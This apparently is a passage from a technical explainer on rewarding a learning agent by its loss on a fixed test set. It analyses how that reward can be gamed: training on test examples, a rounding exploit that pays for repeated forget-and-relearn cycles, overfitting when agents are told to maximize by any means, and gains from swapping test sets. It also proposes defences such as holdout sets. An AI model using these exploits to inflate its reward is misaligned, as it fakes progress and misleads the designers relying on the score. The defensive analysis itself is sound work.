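If a model trains on the test examples themselves, the score no longer measures real progress. Mittal and Gupta trained a model on a test set of 24 examples. Its progress was +2.39 on those examples but −1.50 on fresh ones, so it received a large reward even though it had gotten worse.

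Two of the protections, the Ladder and rounding, affect whether the reward penalizes forgetting. The Ladder never releases a higher loss, so a reward based on it follows the record rule and does not penalize forgetting. Rounding can preserve the penalty, but only if the designer rounds the loss rather than each reward. Suppose the designer rounds each reward to the nearest 0.1. If the loss rises by 0.04 on each of ten steps, every penalty rounds to zero. If the loss then falls by 0.4 in one step, the agent earns 0.4 although the model is back where it started, and the agent can repeat the cycle. Rounding the loss before subtracting prevents this, because the rewards then add up to the difference between the first and last rounded losses, which is zero over a full cycle.

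Evidence from ordinary machine learning suggests that reusing the same evaluation data often does less damage than the worst case. Bertran and colleagues gave research agents numerical validation scores on eight tasks, including image recognition and language modelling. Performance on a separate hidden set followed the validation scores closely throughout. When the agents saw only whether each model beat the previous best, they did as well or slightly better on the hidden set.

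Their explanation is that good training methods have short descriptions. They had another model summarize each improved method in at most 32 tokens (short pieces of text) and gave the summary to a new agent with no access to the validation data. The new agent matched the original result to within 5% in 38 of 41 cases, so the methods had not relied on much detail from the validation set.

The same agents did overfit when Bertran and colleagues gave them the validation examples and told them to maximize the score by any means. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the hidden result. A new agent working from a short summary could not reproduce any of these 38 results, or 6 of the other 64. A designer could use this kind of reproduction test to look for false progress. But these agents were searching for training methods. A reward-trained agent may adjust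 its behaviour after thousands of separate scores, so the reassuring results may not apply to it.

A simpler check is to keep a second test set that never produces a reward. If a model's progress is much larger on the rewarded set than on the second set, the reward has stopped measuring true improvement. Blum and Hardt describe a similar practice at Kaggle, a company that runs machine learning competitions, which ranks entries on one part of the test data during a competition and on another part at the end.

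### What a fixed set leaves out

The agent earns nothing for learning a skill that the test set does not cover, however useful the skill is. If learning to open a new kind of door raises the loss on the test set by 0.1, the agent loses reward and would do better to leave the door alone. Forgetting a skill outside the set does not reduce the agent's reward, and relearning it earns none. The agent therefore can't gain reward by repeating the cycle, but it also has no reason to keep the skill.

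The penalty for forgetting can also be very small for skills that the set covers. If 5 of 512 examples test a rare skill and the loss on each rises by 3, the average loss rises by only 0.03. With N = 1,000, that is far smaller than the 0.94 of false progress that the bound allows. The designer can include more examples of the skill, but then the set no longer reflects how often the skill is needed.

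A fixed test set requires someone to decide what the agent should learn and how much each part matters. Mittal and Gupta point out that their theorem does not guarantee that the test set covers everything the designer cares about, or that an agent with a good score is safe. They knew their puzzle families in advance, which made a representative set much easier to generate than it would be for an unfamiliar environment.

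Testing also takes computation, but the amount per step stays constant, unlike with whole-history scoring. If each of the 32 families has 512 test examples, the set has 16,384 examples. Testing the model on all of them after each of 5,000 steps takes about 82 million predictions.

### Replacing the test set

Designers may want to replace a test set that has leaked or no longer covers the right skills. If they replace set A with set B during training and subtract the new model's loss on B from the old model's loss on A, the reward includes the difference in difficulty between the sets. A model with a loss of 2.0 on A and 1.2 on B would earn 0.8 without learning anything.

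To avoid this, they must score both models on B from the first comparison after the change. The total is then

[E_A(0) − E_A(s)] + [E_B(s) − E_B(T)]

The agent no longer earns anything for the replacement itself. Rewards cancel within each period but not across the two. After the change, the agent can forget whatever only A tested without losing reward, and if the designer later brings A back, the agent can earn reward for relearning that material. A designer who switched between the two sets on a schedule would recreate the two-skill cycle of a recent window.

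A designer who has kept a copy of the starting model can make an exact correction by scoring that copy on B and adjusting the agent's running total to E_B(0) − E_B(s). From then on, the total equals the improvement on B since the start of training. The adjustment may be a large gain or loss unrelated to the agent's latest actions, which could make learning from the reward harder.

If every replacement is a new random sample of the same kind of data, the true loss stays the same and only the measurement errors differ. Each set can add as much as 2Δ of false progress, so with 2Δ = 0.17, ten sets allow up to 1.7 in total. But the agent also gets less feedback from each set before the designer retires it, which keeps that set's Δ smaller. Replacement is therefore most useful when leakage is a bigger problem than sampling error, as it was for the set of 200 examples.
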